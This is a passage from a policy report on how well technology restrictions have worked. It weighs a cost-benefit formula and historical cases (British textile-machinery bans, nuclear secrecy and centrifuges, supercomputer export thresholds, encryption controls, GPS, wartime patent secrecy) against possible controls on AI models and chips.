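| Share recovered through substitutes (s) | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Benefit lost by legitimate users (B) | 10 | 40 |
| Cost of enforcement (E) | 5 | 10 |
| Net value | 65 | −20 |

Restricting the specialised tool prevents 80 units of harm at a cost of 15, while restricting the general model prevents 30 at a cost of 50.

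In this example, the restriction fails only if substitutes improve and costs rise together. The net value would still be 15 if s rose to 0.7 while B and E stayed low, and 30 if B and E rose while s stayed at 0.2. With a general purpose technology, both changes will often happen together, because wide use raises the cost to legitimate users and gives more people a reason to develop substitutes.

A general model might also be able to do more harm than a specialised tool. If H were 200 instead of 100, restricting the general model would have a net value of 10, despite all its other disadvantages. Generality alone therefore does not determine whether a restriction is worthwhile.

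The formula treats s as fixed, although substitutes take time to become available. In 1988 the only American maker of a rayon fibre needed for missiles and rockets announced that it was closing. Other fibres could have replaced the rayon, but Ding and Dafoe report that approving and adapting them would have taken longer than the existing stock would last. Suppose that s for the general model is 0.1 in the first year, 0.4 in the second and 0.8 in the third, and the other numbers stay the same. The net value is then 40, 10 and −30, so the restriction is worth having for two years and the government should lift it before the third.

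The losses to legitimate users may take longer to appear. In *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, a model of growth driven by successive general purpose technologies, output may grow slowly or even fall until firms have developed enough complementary inputs. An early restriction could therefore seem to do little harm because most of the benefits it prevents would have come later.

The formula omits retaliation. A country that loses access to AI models or chips may restrict something the other side needs, such as gallium, and the resulting losses could outweigh a positive result from the formula. The formula also does not specify whose losses count. A government that ignores foreign users will calculate a smaller B than one that includes them.

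The formula also leaves out what a government might gain by agreeing to end a restriction. Iran's foreign minister made sanctions relief, including an end to the SWIFT ban, a condition of the 2015 nuclear deal. The ban therefore gave American and European negotiators something to trade, whatever its effect on Iran's banks.

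## Historical cases: industrial machinery and nuclear weapons

A case history can show how officials enforced a restriction and how people got round it, but not what would have happened without it. The Marginal Revolution blog post *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018) reports that spindles, which researchers date to 1779, took an average of 130 years to reach poorer countries. Britain restricted exports of spinning machinery for much of that time, but the long delay doesn't show that the ban worked. About half of the average delay came after Parliament repealed the ban in 1843, when anyone could buy the machines legally.

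Surviving records can make restrictions look more or less effective than they were. Customs officers recorded the cargoes they seized but not the ones they missed, and nobody listed the foreign buyers who gave up. British machinery and nuclear weapons are two of the best-documented cases, but they may not be typical.

### Britain's bans on emigration and machinery exports

In *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, the economic historian David Jeremy (1973) counts ten major laws that Parliament passed between 1695 and 1799 to keep skilled workers and machinery at home. The first covered the stocking frame, a knitting machine. An act of 1718 made it a crime to recruit certain artisans for work abroad, and in 1749 Parliament extended this to workers in every branch of manufacturing. From 1774, Parliament also banned the export of cotton and linen tools. Under an Irish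 act of 1785, a recruiter of textile workers faced a £500 fine and a year in prison.

Workers left anyway. Joseph Hague sailed from Liverpool in May 1774 and by the next spring had built the first known spinning jenny in Philadelphia, about five years after the English patent. The jenny was a fairly simple machine that let one person spin many threads at once. In April 1775 the *Pennsylvania Magazine* printed a drawing and description of another Philadelphia jenny, already with improvements on the patented design.

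Machines were much less useful without a mechanic. In 1783 someone shipped a spinning mule, a newer machine for finer yarn, to Philadelphia, but Hague could not assemble it. Jeremy concludes that transferring a new technology for the first time required someone who understood it, and that drawings and models were enough only for later improvements.

The most famous emigrant was Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in the English cotton industry. He decided to leave after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had rewarded a machine builder. According to Lehigh University's *Samuel Slater*, he hid his trade from the authorities when he left in 1789. With local money and skilled helpers, he reproduced Richard Arkwright's spinning and carding machines. In 1793, 24 years after Arkwright patented his spinning machine, Slater opened the first successful American cotton mill.

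The ban probably explains only part of that delay, because the American War of Independence also interrupted trade and early American manufacturers lacked capital and experienced workers. Jeremy attributes the timing to markets and technical limits as well as to efforts to help or hinder the transfer. By the mid-nineteenth century, the United States was the world's second-largest textile producer, according to the economist Joshua Rosenbloom.

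France recruited more systematically. *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer*, a study of Britain and France in the eighteenth century, describes how the French kept acquiring British workers and machines despite the laws. Witnesses told Parliament in 1824 that French employers or their agents visited English workshops, probably at mealtimes or closing time, and offered high wages. Some employers later sent their recruits back to England to get newer machines and more workers.

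### From smuggled people to smuggled parts

Parliament let artisans emigrate freely from 1824 but kept the ban on exporting many machines, while the Board of Trade licensed exceptions. The resulting rules were inconsistent. By 1841 a British firm could freely export steam engines and most machine tools, and it could get a licence to export machines that prepared fibre for spinning, but it generally could not export the spinning machines themselves. In a debate recorded in Hansard as *Exportation of Machinery*, Mark Philips, a member of Parliament for Manchester, said that Britain was exporting about as many machine tools each year as eight or ten of its largest machine works needed. Foreigners could use these tools to build the banned machines.

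Philips also read out the machine makers' figures for the cost of smuggling. Smuggling added 40 to 50 per cent to the cost of bulky machines, 10 to 25 per cent to that of small ones, and an average of 25 per cent to that of a complete cotton mill. One exporter boasted of shipping 500 blades for cloth-finishing machines as "chaff cutters". Another told the Board of Trade that his machine would leave within 24 hours whether or not he got a licence. The machine makers wanted the ban repealed, so they had reason to make smuggling sound easy. Even so, by their figures, the ban acted like a tax, raising the price of British machinery abroad without cutting off the supply.

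William Gladstone, then President of the Board of Trade, proposed full repeal in 1843. According to Hansard, he told the Commons that smugglers sent machines out in separate parts. When customs officers seized some of the parts, hardly anyone else wanted them, so the owners could buy them back cheaply and export them again. In the Lords debate, Hansard records the Earl of Dalhousie quoting a witness who said he could export Edinburgh Castle that way.

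Gladstone estimated that repeal would cut a foreign manufacturer's machinery costs by only 5 to 10 per cent. Supporters of the ban had themselves said that machinery made up no more than 5 per cent of the value of finished goods. The ban therefore added between a quarter and a half of one per cent to foreigners' total costs. It had also helped to create competitors. Belgian machine makers exported £69,000 worth of machinery in 1834 and £236,000 worth in 1838, though Gladstone admitted that 1838 was exceptional.

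Opponents of repeal disputed that the ban was unenforceable. Charles Hindley, who represented the textile town of Ashton, wanted machine makers to give officials a regular list of everything they built, since workers and neighbours generally knew when a machine was for export. Parliament never tried this. Gladstone's argument depended partly on British politics, because officials would have had to inspect every outgoing parcel and he thought the country would never pay for that. The case therefore shows that a weak customs service could not enforce the ban, but not whether a stronger one could have.

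### Why wide use made secrecy harder

Individual manufacturers guarded their methods. Many mills had high walls and a gatehouse, and some artisans refused to train foreigners because they expected this to lower their own wages. Jeremy's later paper, *The Invention and Diffusion of New Technology in the Global Cotton Industry*, calls secretiveness the greatest barrier to the worldwide spread of cotton and machine-making technology. Private secrecy may therefore have slowed that spread more than the export laws did.

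But a successful machine soon had many owners, each employing people who learned how it worked. A foreign recruiter needed to persuade only one suitable worker from any mill. Machine making also became a separate industry with an interest in selling abroad. In the mid-1820s, Manchester's machine makers petitioned for repeal of the export ban. Hansard records their complaint that foreigners who would rather have bought English machines were hiring English artisans to build them.

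The same growth made the restriction more complicated to run. Officials had to decide which machines to release, based on applications from firms that knew far more about the machines than they did. Using the Board of Trade's records, Jeremy (1977) found in *Damming the Flood* that the policy became more contradictory and harder to enforce, despite the officials' ingenuity.

### Nuclear secrecy

Nuclear weapons, by contrast, began almost entirely under government control. During the Second World War the American government paid for the bomb project, employed or contracted nearly everyone who worked on it, and was the only customer. Congress kept this arrangement in peacetime with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of the country's fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction) and of the plants that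 made it.

The act also introduced the born-secret doctrine, under which information about making nuclear weapons or fissile material is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Other information normally becomes secret only when officials classify it. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung et al., 2021) notes that many legal experts would consider a born-secret law for AI unconstitutional.

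Congress added a narrower power in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. When someone applies for a patent on an invention made in the United States, defence agencies can ask the Patent Office to forbid its disclosure. The order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. Fischer and colleagues point out that the power covers only inventions for which someone seeks a patent.

Secrecy did not preserve the American monopoly for long. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, helped by designs that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed to it from the Los Alamos laboratory. Britain, which had worked on the wartime project and then lost access under the 1946 act, tested its own in 1952.

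The doctrine faced its main court test in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. When *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, prepared to print his article, the government obtained a court order to stop it. During the case, a researcher found a revealing weapons report, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case and *The Progressive* published the article, so no higher court decided whether the doctrine was constitutional.

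The injunction had delayed Morland's article by about six months, but it could not stop other people from combining the same public facts. By suing, the government had also publicly signaled that the article was worth reading.

### Control of material

Morland's readers still couldn't build a hydrogen bomb. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) calls the production of fissile material the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that uranium weapons need. The rest is nearly all uranium-238, which is chemically almost identical, so engineers have to separate the two by their slight difference in weight.

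The wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium by pumping uranium gas through porous barriers thousands of times. According to the nuclear policy scholar R. Scott Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), the plant employed 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres under one roof and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. A rival that knew exactly how the plant worked might still have been unable to afford one.

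Such plants were also hard to hide. According to a discussion below *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012), the CIA found an enrichment plant it had not known about by studying a Soviet magazine photograph of an electrical control room and tracing where the power was going. Producing plutonium, the other route to a bomb, releases a distinctive gas that intelligence agencies could detect in the air.

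Inspectors can also track nuclear material by quantity, which they can't do with knowledge, because a person who shares it still has it. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb. Its inspectors compare a country's records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras between visits.

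These controls worked better than secrecy did, though not perfectly. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. By 2014, nearly seventy years after the first bombs, nine states had nuclear weapons, but far more had scientists who understood them.

### Centrifuges and Kemp's challenge

Large, visible enrichment plants had helped governments control access to nuclear weapons, but the gas centrifuge removed much of that advantage. A centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast, so the heavier molecules move outwards and the lighter ones collect nearer the centre. Each machine separates the gas only slightly, so engineers connect many in series.

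American scientists tried centrifuges during the war but gave up in 1944. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, the physicists Max Steenbeck, a German, and Gernot Zippe, an Austrian, solved the remaining problems while prisoners in the Soviet Union. They balanced the spinning tube on a needle, let it settle around its own centre of rotation and drove it with electromagnetic fields. None of these ideas required unusual materials, and engineers had known the principles since about 1900. After his release in 1956, Zippe demonstrated the design in Europe and the United States and wrote unclassified reports on it, with diagrams, at the University of Virginia.

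The United States tried to make centrifuge research secret in 1960. By then researchers abroad had made the important advances, so the restrictions mostly affected Americans. The government had reason to worry about proliferation. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes a contractor's study that found "it would not be too difficult" to build a small secret plant able to supply a few weapons.

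Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly every state can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or materials that export controls could block. By his account, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost perhaps $20 million.

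Kemp examined the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. He concluded that the technical barrier to building centrifuges disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary manufacturing became advanced enough to produce them. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries succeeded with minimal technical and human resources. Peter Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, says that 13 of 20 countries built enrichment plants without outside help.

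A sample of centrifuge programmes leaves out governments that never started because the task looked too hard, so it may make the technology look easier than it is. Some programmes also went badly. Iran began work in the mid-1980s and bought designs and parts from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan. It announced its first enriched uranium only in 2006, after a pause negotiated by European governments. Kemp himself thinks export controls can slow a country with weak research institutions, as in Libya and possibly Iraq. He also thinks they help against more advanced centrifuges and other routes to a bomb.

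If so many states could enrich uranium, something else must explain why so few have nuclear weapons. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives much of the credit to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, under which most states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. He counts only nine members known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining, and most of those stopped well short of a bomb. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but never built weapons. Kemp thinks most such states valued good relations with the United States and its allies more than a bomb they did not urgently need.

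The effects of the treaty and the material controls are hard to separate, because inspections help control material and also reduce the demand for weapons. A state that expects inspectors to catch its neighbour cheating has less reason to want a bomb of its own. Membership by itself is also weak evidence that the treaty restrained anyone, since governments with no interest in nuclear weapons had the least to lose by signing.

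### Why the two cases came out differently

Britain tried to restrict machines that thousands of people used, that many firms wanted to sell, and that foreign buyers could often copy once they had one. Early nuclear controls covered a few state-owned plants and a material that had to be made gram by gram, and no private industry was pressing to export bombs. These advantages can disappear even if the end product stays the same. Once centrifuges let a small team make the material in an ordinary building, controls had to rely much more on persuading states not to want it.

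Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose to control AI chips much as inspectors control fissile material. States would locate existing chips, partly by looking for heavy electricity use, and would ban clusters of chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored sites. The proposal also restricts research into better training methods, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing. Without that restriction, a chip limit could become ineffective, as controls designed around Oak Ridge did.

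Factors other than how the technologies were built may also explain the difference. Twentieth-century governments had better intelligence and far more power over trade than the British customs service. Local conditions mattered too. Clark and Feenstra argue in *Technology in the Great Divergence* that poor countries could obtain the new technologies but fell behind after 1800 because they used them less efficiently.

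The largest difference may be demand. Almost any country could profit from cotton machinery, whereas most governments decided they were safer or better off without nuclear weapons. AI is closer to cotton machinery in this respect, since nearly every state has commercial reasons to want it. Similar controls would therefore probably work less well on AI than they did on nuclear weapons, even if chips stay as scarce and as easy to detect as fissile material once was.

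## Historical cases: supercomputers, encryption and satellite navigation

Supercomputers are a more direct test of whether architecture matters than cotton machinery or nuclear weapons, because they changed form while the controls were in force. In the 1980s a few American and Japanese firms built them as single large machines. By 2000 a skilled team could get similar power by linking ordinary computers. Encryption and satellite navigation are useful comparisons because encryption software cost almost nothing to copy, while the US government ran its navigation system as a service from its own satellites.

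### CoCom and the Cold War controls

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. Its members agreed on a common list of restricted goods, and the committee could stop a member from exporting them.

*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the US government, describes how export controls on computers narrowed. Until the mid-1980s the United States restricted sales of nearly all computers to communist countries. Personal computers made this impractical because manufacturers around the world were producing them by the million, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department stopped restricting models such as the IBM PC-XT. Supercomputers still came from only two countries. In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed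 to coordinate their exports, and for seven years they simply kept a list of the ten or so fastest models.

Goodman and his co-authors judged the Cold War controls "effective beyond reasonable expectations" and knew of few cases in which a hostile country had secretly obtained and used a Western supercomputer. But CoCom was only one reason for the Soviet Union's weakness in computing. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994), which had several Russian co-authors, also blames the cumbersome Soviet political and economic system. Soviet factories could not reliably mass-produce chips with more than about 30,000 transistors, while Western firms were putting over a million on a chip. Soviet policy itself had forbidden computer designers to use Western components.

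CoCom ended in 1994, partly because its members could not agree on which countries to restrict. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, is much looser. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a briefing for Congress, explains that members report their exports and refusals to each other but make their own licensing decisions. One member may therefore sell a buyer what another has refused.

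### A speed limit for exports

A list of named models went out of date quickly, so in 1990 CoCom adopted a general measure of computing power called MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). Manufacturers calculated a computer's rating from its hardware, mainly from how many operations its processors could theoretically perform each second and the length of the numbers they handled. Exporters needed a licence for any computer rated above a threshold.

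From 1996 the threshold depended on the destination. The United States sorted countries into four tiers:

- Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licences.
- Tier 2, which included most of Latin America and much of Asia, needed them above 10,000 MTOPS.
- Tier 3 had about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Civilian buyers there needed licences above 7,000 MTOPS and military buyers above 2,000.
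- Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya, could buy almost nothing.

Exporters now had to decide for themselves whether a buyer in China or Russia was civilian. Licence applications fell from 459 in 1995 to 125 in 1997. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the rules, and Russia agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre only after two years of negotiations. American officials also traced a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military research institute, which returned it.

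The table sets the thresholds beside the speeds of hardware that was on general sale. From 1996 the thresholds are those for Tier 3.

| Date | Licence threshold (MTOPS) | Hardware on general sale |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Some workstations exceeded the threshold by early 1993 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | A workstation with a DEC Alpha chip (1995): 172 |
| 1996 | 2,000 military; 7,000 civilian | Most powerful widely sold systems: about 4,800 (forecast) |
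| August 2000 | 28,000 | One mass-market chip: 3,000 to 4,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | One new chip: about 6,100 |
| 2002 | 190,000 | A popular server with 32 chips: 190,000 |
| 2004 | 190,000 | A new desktop computer: 6,000 to 12,000 |

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. An ordinary desktop computer bought in 2004 was 30 to 60 times as fast as a machine that had needed a licence in 1992. Officials mostly raised the threshold to keep up with the market. They set it at 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000 because they expected computers rated at 26,000 to be widely available within months.

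### The range in which a threshold can work

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart tried to find a more rigorous basis for choosing the threshold. They argued that controls on supercomputers make sense only if some important military uses need very fast computers, some hostile countries are capable of those uses, and the computers have features that make them possible to control.

The last condition sets a lower bound on the threshold. Below a certain speed, computers are too small, cheap and numerous, and pass through too many dealers, for officials to track. If a restricted country can already build or buy something faster, the lower bound is the speed of that machine instead. Military uses set the upper bound. A government should set the threshold below the computing power needed for the least demanding military use that it can still prevent, because a higher threshold would let buyers get computers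 for that use without a licence.

By the study's estimate, the lower bound was about 4,200 MTOPS in mid-1995. One group of military research uses needed at least 7,000, and one group of battlefield uses, such as detailed weather forecasting and defence against cruise missiles, needed at least 10,000. A threshold between 4,200 and 7,000 could therefore protect both groups. By its projection, the lower bound would reach about 7,600 in 1997. The government would then have to give up protecting the research uses and set a threshold between 7,600 and 10,000 to protect the battlefield ones. Before the end of the decade, the lower bound would pass 16,000, and a threshold would be worth having only if it protected uses that needed more than that.

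The range keeps moving because computers get faster while the power needed for a given job stays the same, or falls as software improves. Engineers designed the F-22, then America's most advanced fighter, on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. By August 2000 a single mass-market chip had three or four times that rating. Controls can therefore last only if new uses that need the fastest machines keep appearing. By 1995 the basic computing for nuclear weapons and codebreaking, the original reasons for the controls, was below the lower bound.

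The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, criticised the study in 1998. Its evidence appears in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' hearing record, *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). GAO said the study lacked the data to show that computers below its lower bound were uncontrollable, and had not assessed what hostile countries could do with faster ones. GAO's own research suggested that countries such as China could not easily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions, because subsidiaries of American firms dominated the market abroad.

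The study's principal author replied that the government did not have enough data to assess what those countries could do. The study had recommended collecting more. For Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), the Stanford team again asked the national security agencies which countries could use supercomputers for which purposes, and received few answers. The team concluded that the controls were still viable but much weaker than before.

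GAO was right that the lower bound rested partly on judgement. The 1995 study itself acknowledged that controllability is a matter of degree and depends on how much a government is willing to spend. But GAO's evidence about foreign suppliers was about complete computers, and the bigger threat to the controls came from computers that buyers assembled themselves.

### How clusters undid the rule

A cluster is a group of ordinary computers that work on one problem together. Software divides the problem into parts, sends each part to a different machine, and passes intermediate results between the machines over a network. Twenty computers rated at 3,500 MTOPS each have a nominal total of 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the August 2000 threshold, although none of them would have needed a licence. The cluster's actual performance is lower because the machines spend time exchanging data.

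A buyer could also get round the rule by ordering a computer rated below the 7,000 MTOPS threshold and later adding processors that were each too slow to require notice to the government. *Concerns Over High Performance Computer*, from a congressional investigation of technology transfers to China, cites a Defense Department warning about this.

In the early 1990s, software was an obstacle to building a powerful parallel computer. Goodman, Levin and their co-authors noted that Intel had spent millions of dollars and hundreds of person-years on the software for its own parallel machines, which were nearly useless without it. The chips were easy to obtain, since a suitcase could hold tens or hundreds. By 2000, however, cluster software was widely available, some of it free on the internet, and universities around the world taught students to program such systems. Once people could copy the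 software, they could combine uncontrolled chips into the kind of computer the government was still trying to control.

India bought a Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting in 1986, but American conditions kept its other scientists from using it. Frustrated by these conditions and by the high price of foreign machines, Indian engineers built their own from commercially available chips, introducing the Param 8600 in 1992. The restrictions had thus helped make India an exporter of supercomputers, and by 1995 more than 30 Param systems were running in India and abroad, including in Canada, France and Germany.

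GAO's *Export Controls* (December 2000) concluded that the American system was ineffective because it controlled individual machines. Government advisers and a national laboratory had confirmed that people could build clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. Officials at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, said that people in China and India had the expertise to build them. GAO also found that the MTOPS rating was out of date because it ignored how quickly a computer could fetch data from memory or move it between processors.

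GAO's finding was about what restricted countries could build, and it did not estimate how much the controls had delayed them or raised their costs. Clusters were harder to run than to build because, without a manufacturer's software to schedule jobs and move data, staff had to do much of the work by hand, though this mattered less where skilled labour was cheap. Some problems could not be divided into parts, and others needed answers faster than a cluster could produce them. The 1995 study had found that about two-thirds of the military research programmes it examined could manage with clusters or networks of uncontrolled computers. Clusters were much less useful aboard aircraft, where space and electricity were limited and vibration could disturb the connections.

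A narrower rule covering only traditional, specialised supercomputers might therefore have survived. Industry experts told GAO that only about 300 of these were sold worldwide each year, and a Defense Department official thought they could still do things worth denying to other countries. Restricting the equipment that links computers looked less promising, because companies in many countries made it. GAO also considered remote monitoring, but officials said it could not reveal what a computer was being used for.

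The Commerce and Defense Departments largely accepted GAO's account of clustering but rejected its call for an expert panel, saying they were already studying the matter. GAO asked for evidence of these studies and received none. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls, but a 1998 law required him to keep them, so he raised the threshold to 85,000 MTOPS instead. In 2005 Wassenaar members replaced MTOPS with a newer measure of speed, though some critics thought this merely substituted one number for another.

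### Encryption and the cost of copying

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption as it did weapons, because it wanted to keep reading other countries' communications. Until the 1970s, governments and a few contractors did most of the advanced work on encryption, so it was fairly easy to keep secret.

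In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which allows people to communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. A year later, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised a practical version, called RSA after their initials. An employee of the National Security Agency, the American codebreaking service, warned an engineering society by letter that publishing such work could break export law, but the researchers published anyway.

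British government mathematicians had made much the same discoveries a few years earlier. Their employer kept the work secret until 1997, but the secrecy gave Britain no lasting monopoly, because the Americans reached the same results independently.

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. The export rules treated printed books more leniently than computer files, so in 1995 MIT Press published the program's code as a book. Supporters in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into working software.

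Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a student, sued the government in 1995. A federal judge ruled that computer code was speech protected by the Constitution, and in 1999 a panel of appeal judges agreed. The full appeals court agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules first. Software companies had also been complaining that they were losing sales to foreign competitors. In January 2000 the government let them export consumer products with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review, and lifted the restrictions on most publicly available code.

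Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, say simply that the encryption controls failed. The controls did fail to keep strong encryption from foreign governments and careful criminals, who could get it free after 1991, but they considerably affected what ordinary people used. For much of the 1990s, American companies could generally export mass-market software only with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as long to guess. Nobody could come close to guessing the 128-bit keys in the American versions of web browsers.

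In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message encrypted by the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days, mostly using spare time on about 120 workstations. An intelligence agency with specialised equipment could presumably have done it much faster. Many Americans used the weak export version too, because they had to show that they were entitled to the strong one before they could get it.

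In 2015, after the rules had ended, researchers found that many web servers still accepted the old export-grade keys and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them. It is harder to say how much the controls delayed strong encryption, because other things also held it back. Few people bought or banked online in the early 1990s, and the American patent on RSA did not expire until September 2000.

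### Satellite navigation as a central service

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is highly centralised. The American military owns the satellites and runs them from its own control stations. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its position, and a receiver works out its distance from the satellite by measuring how long the signal took to arrive. With signals from four satellites, the receiver can calculate its position and correct its clock.

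Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, largely by adding small errors to the satellites' timing. This policy was called Selective Availability. Radio signals travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a timing error a third that long shifts a measured distance by about 100 metres. Civilian receivers were typically accurate only to within about 100 metres, while military receivers had keys to remove the errors.

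Users found a way to correct the deliberate errors in civilian GPS signals without building their own satellites. A receiver at a known location can compare its true position with the one GPS gives and broadcast the correction to nearby receivers. The US Coast Guard ran such a service for ships, correcting errors that another part of the government had introduced. The military itself switched off the errors during the 1991 Gulf War, when it lacked enough military receivers and many of its troops were using civilian ones.

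President Clinton ended Selective Availability in May 2000, but the United States kept the ability to deny the civilian GPS signal in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility alone was enough to make allies and rivals build their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe began offering initial services from Galileo in 2016. China's BeiDou covered its own region by 2012 and the world by 2020. Russia had let GLONASS decay in the 1990s and restored its global coverage in 2011.

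Governments probably had motives besides fear of losing access to GPS for building their own systems. The Soviet Union began launching GLONASS satellites in 1982, and its armed forces would never have relied on an American system in a war. European governments also wanted contracts for their space industries. Still, Europe went ahead with Galileo despite decades of alliance with the United States, which suggests that promises of continued access did not fully reassure even friendly governments.

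Woodward and Rogoyski consider GPS a close parallel to the most advanced AI models, because in both cases one state can cut off a service that much of the world uses. However, GPS satellites broadcast to everyone, and the operator cannot tell who is listening. It can jam an area or encrypt a signal, but it cannot deny the open signal to one user while serving another nearby. The provider of a hosted AI model can close individual accounts, but its customers may be able to switch to a rival's model, whereas Europe and China had to launch their own satellite networks to have an alternative to GPS.

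### Copying, central control and time

| | What others could copy | What remained central | How long denial lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers | Methods and software for linking ordinary machines | The fastest specialised computers | Through the Cold War for the Soviet bloc; for most military research uses, into the 1990s |
| Encryption | Published methods and program code | The settings in American commercial products | Almost no time for determined users after 1991; most of the 1990s for many others |
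| Satellite navigation | The principle, but not the satellites | Satellites, control stations and military keys | Full accuracy until 2000; independent global systems arrived between 2011 and 2020 |

Governments could deny access longest when a substitute required expensive equipment, which can't be copied like a file. Supercomputers became easier to substitute over time. Buyers still needed chips, but these were on sale everywhere, and the scarce knowledge of how to combine them had become software that anyone could download. A government that sets a limit for each item, as the United States did with MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), therefore has to consider how many permitted items a buyer could combine. The same applies to current rules on AI chips, which developers also link together.

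Each control also affected different people. Encryption rules mainly weakened the protection of ordinary users, while the people the government most wanted to monitor could choose stronger encryption. Selective Availability inconvenienced sailors and surveyors but did not stop other states from planning their own navigation satellites. The computer rules came closer to affecting their intended targets, because Russian and Chinese weapons laboratories wanted the restricted machines and sometimes went to great trouble to get them.

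Architecture only partly explains how these controls ended. In 2000, the same US administration relaxed the encryption rules in January, ended Selective Availability in May and raised the computer threshold to 28,000 MTOPS in August. By then the Soviet Union was gone and American technology companies were pressing for freer exports. In a more hostile world, the United States might have kept some of these controls longer, even if they did more harm to American firms and users.

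## Statistical studies of secrecy orders, bans and export controls

To measure what a restriction did, researchers must estimate what would have happened without it. The usual method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in a restricted group with the change in a similar unrestricted one. Suppose restricted firms go from 20 patents a year to 21, while similar unrestricted firms go from 10 to 13. The method assumes that the restricted firms would also have gained three patents a year without the restriction. They gained one, so the estimated effect is a loss of two patents a year.

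The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the restriction. Researchers usually check that the groups followed similar trends beforehand, but this cannot prove that the trends would have stayed similar. The comparison is also biased if the restriction affects the unrestricted group, for example if customers switch to it from the restricted firms. Such effects are likely when many sectors use the same technology.

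The secrecy orders, bans and export controls that economists have studied covered different technologies in different decades, so differences in their results could have many causes. Isolating the effect of architecture would require comparing the same restriction on two equally useful technologies, one supplied by a single service and the other built into thousands of products, and none of these studies does that.

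### Patent secrecy in the Second World War

During World War II, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, about one in 25 filed. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, identified 8,475 of these applications in government archives, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He compared them with other patents from the same technical class and year, including about 13,000 that officials had considered for secrecy but did not restrict. He excluded the atomic bomb project, whose patents stayed secret after the war.

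Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, which could bias a simple comparison with other patents. Later patents cited the secret inventions over one and a half times as often as typical patents of the same class and year, which could make secrecy appear to help innovation. Gross avoided this problem by using differences in how long the orders lasted. The government lifted nearly all of them on 30 November 1945, so inventors who had applied early in the war had to keep their work secret for years, while those who applied in 1945 had to do so for only months. Any harm from secrecy should therefore have been greater for the earlier inventions.

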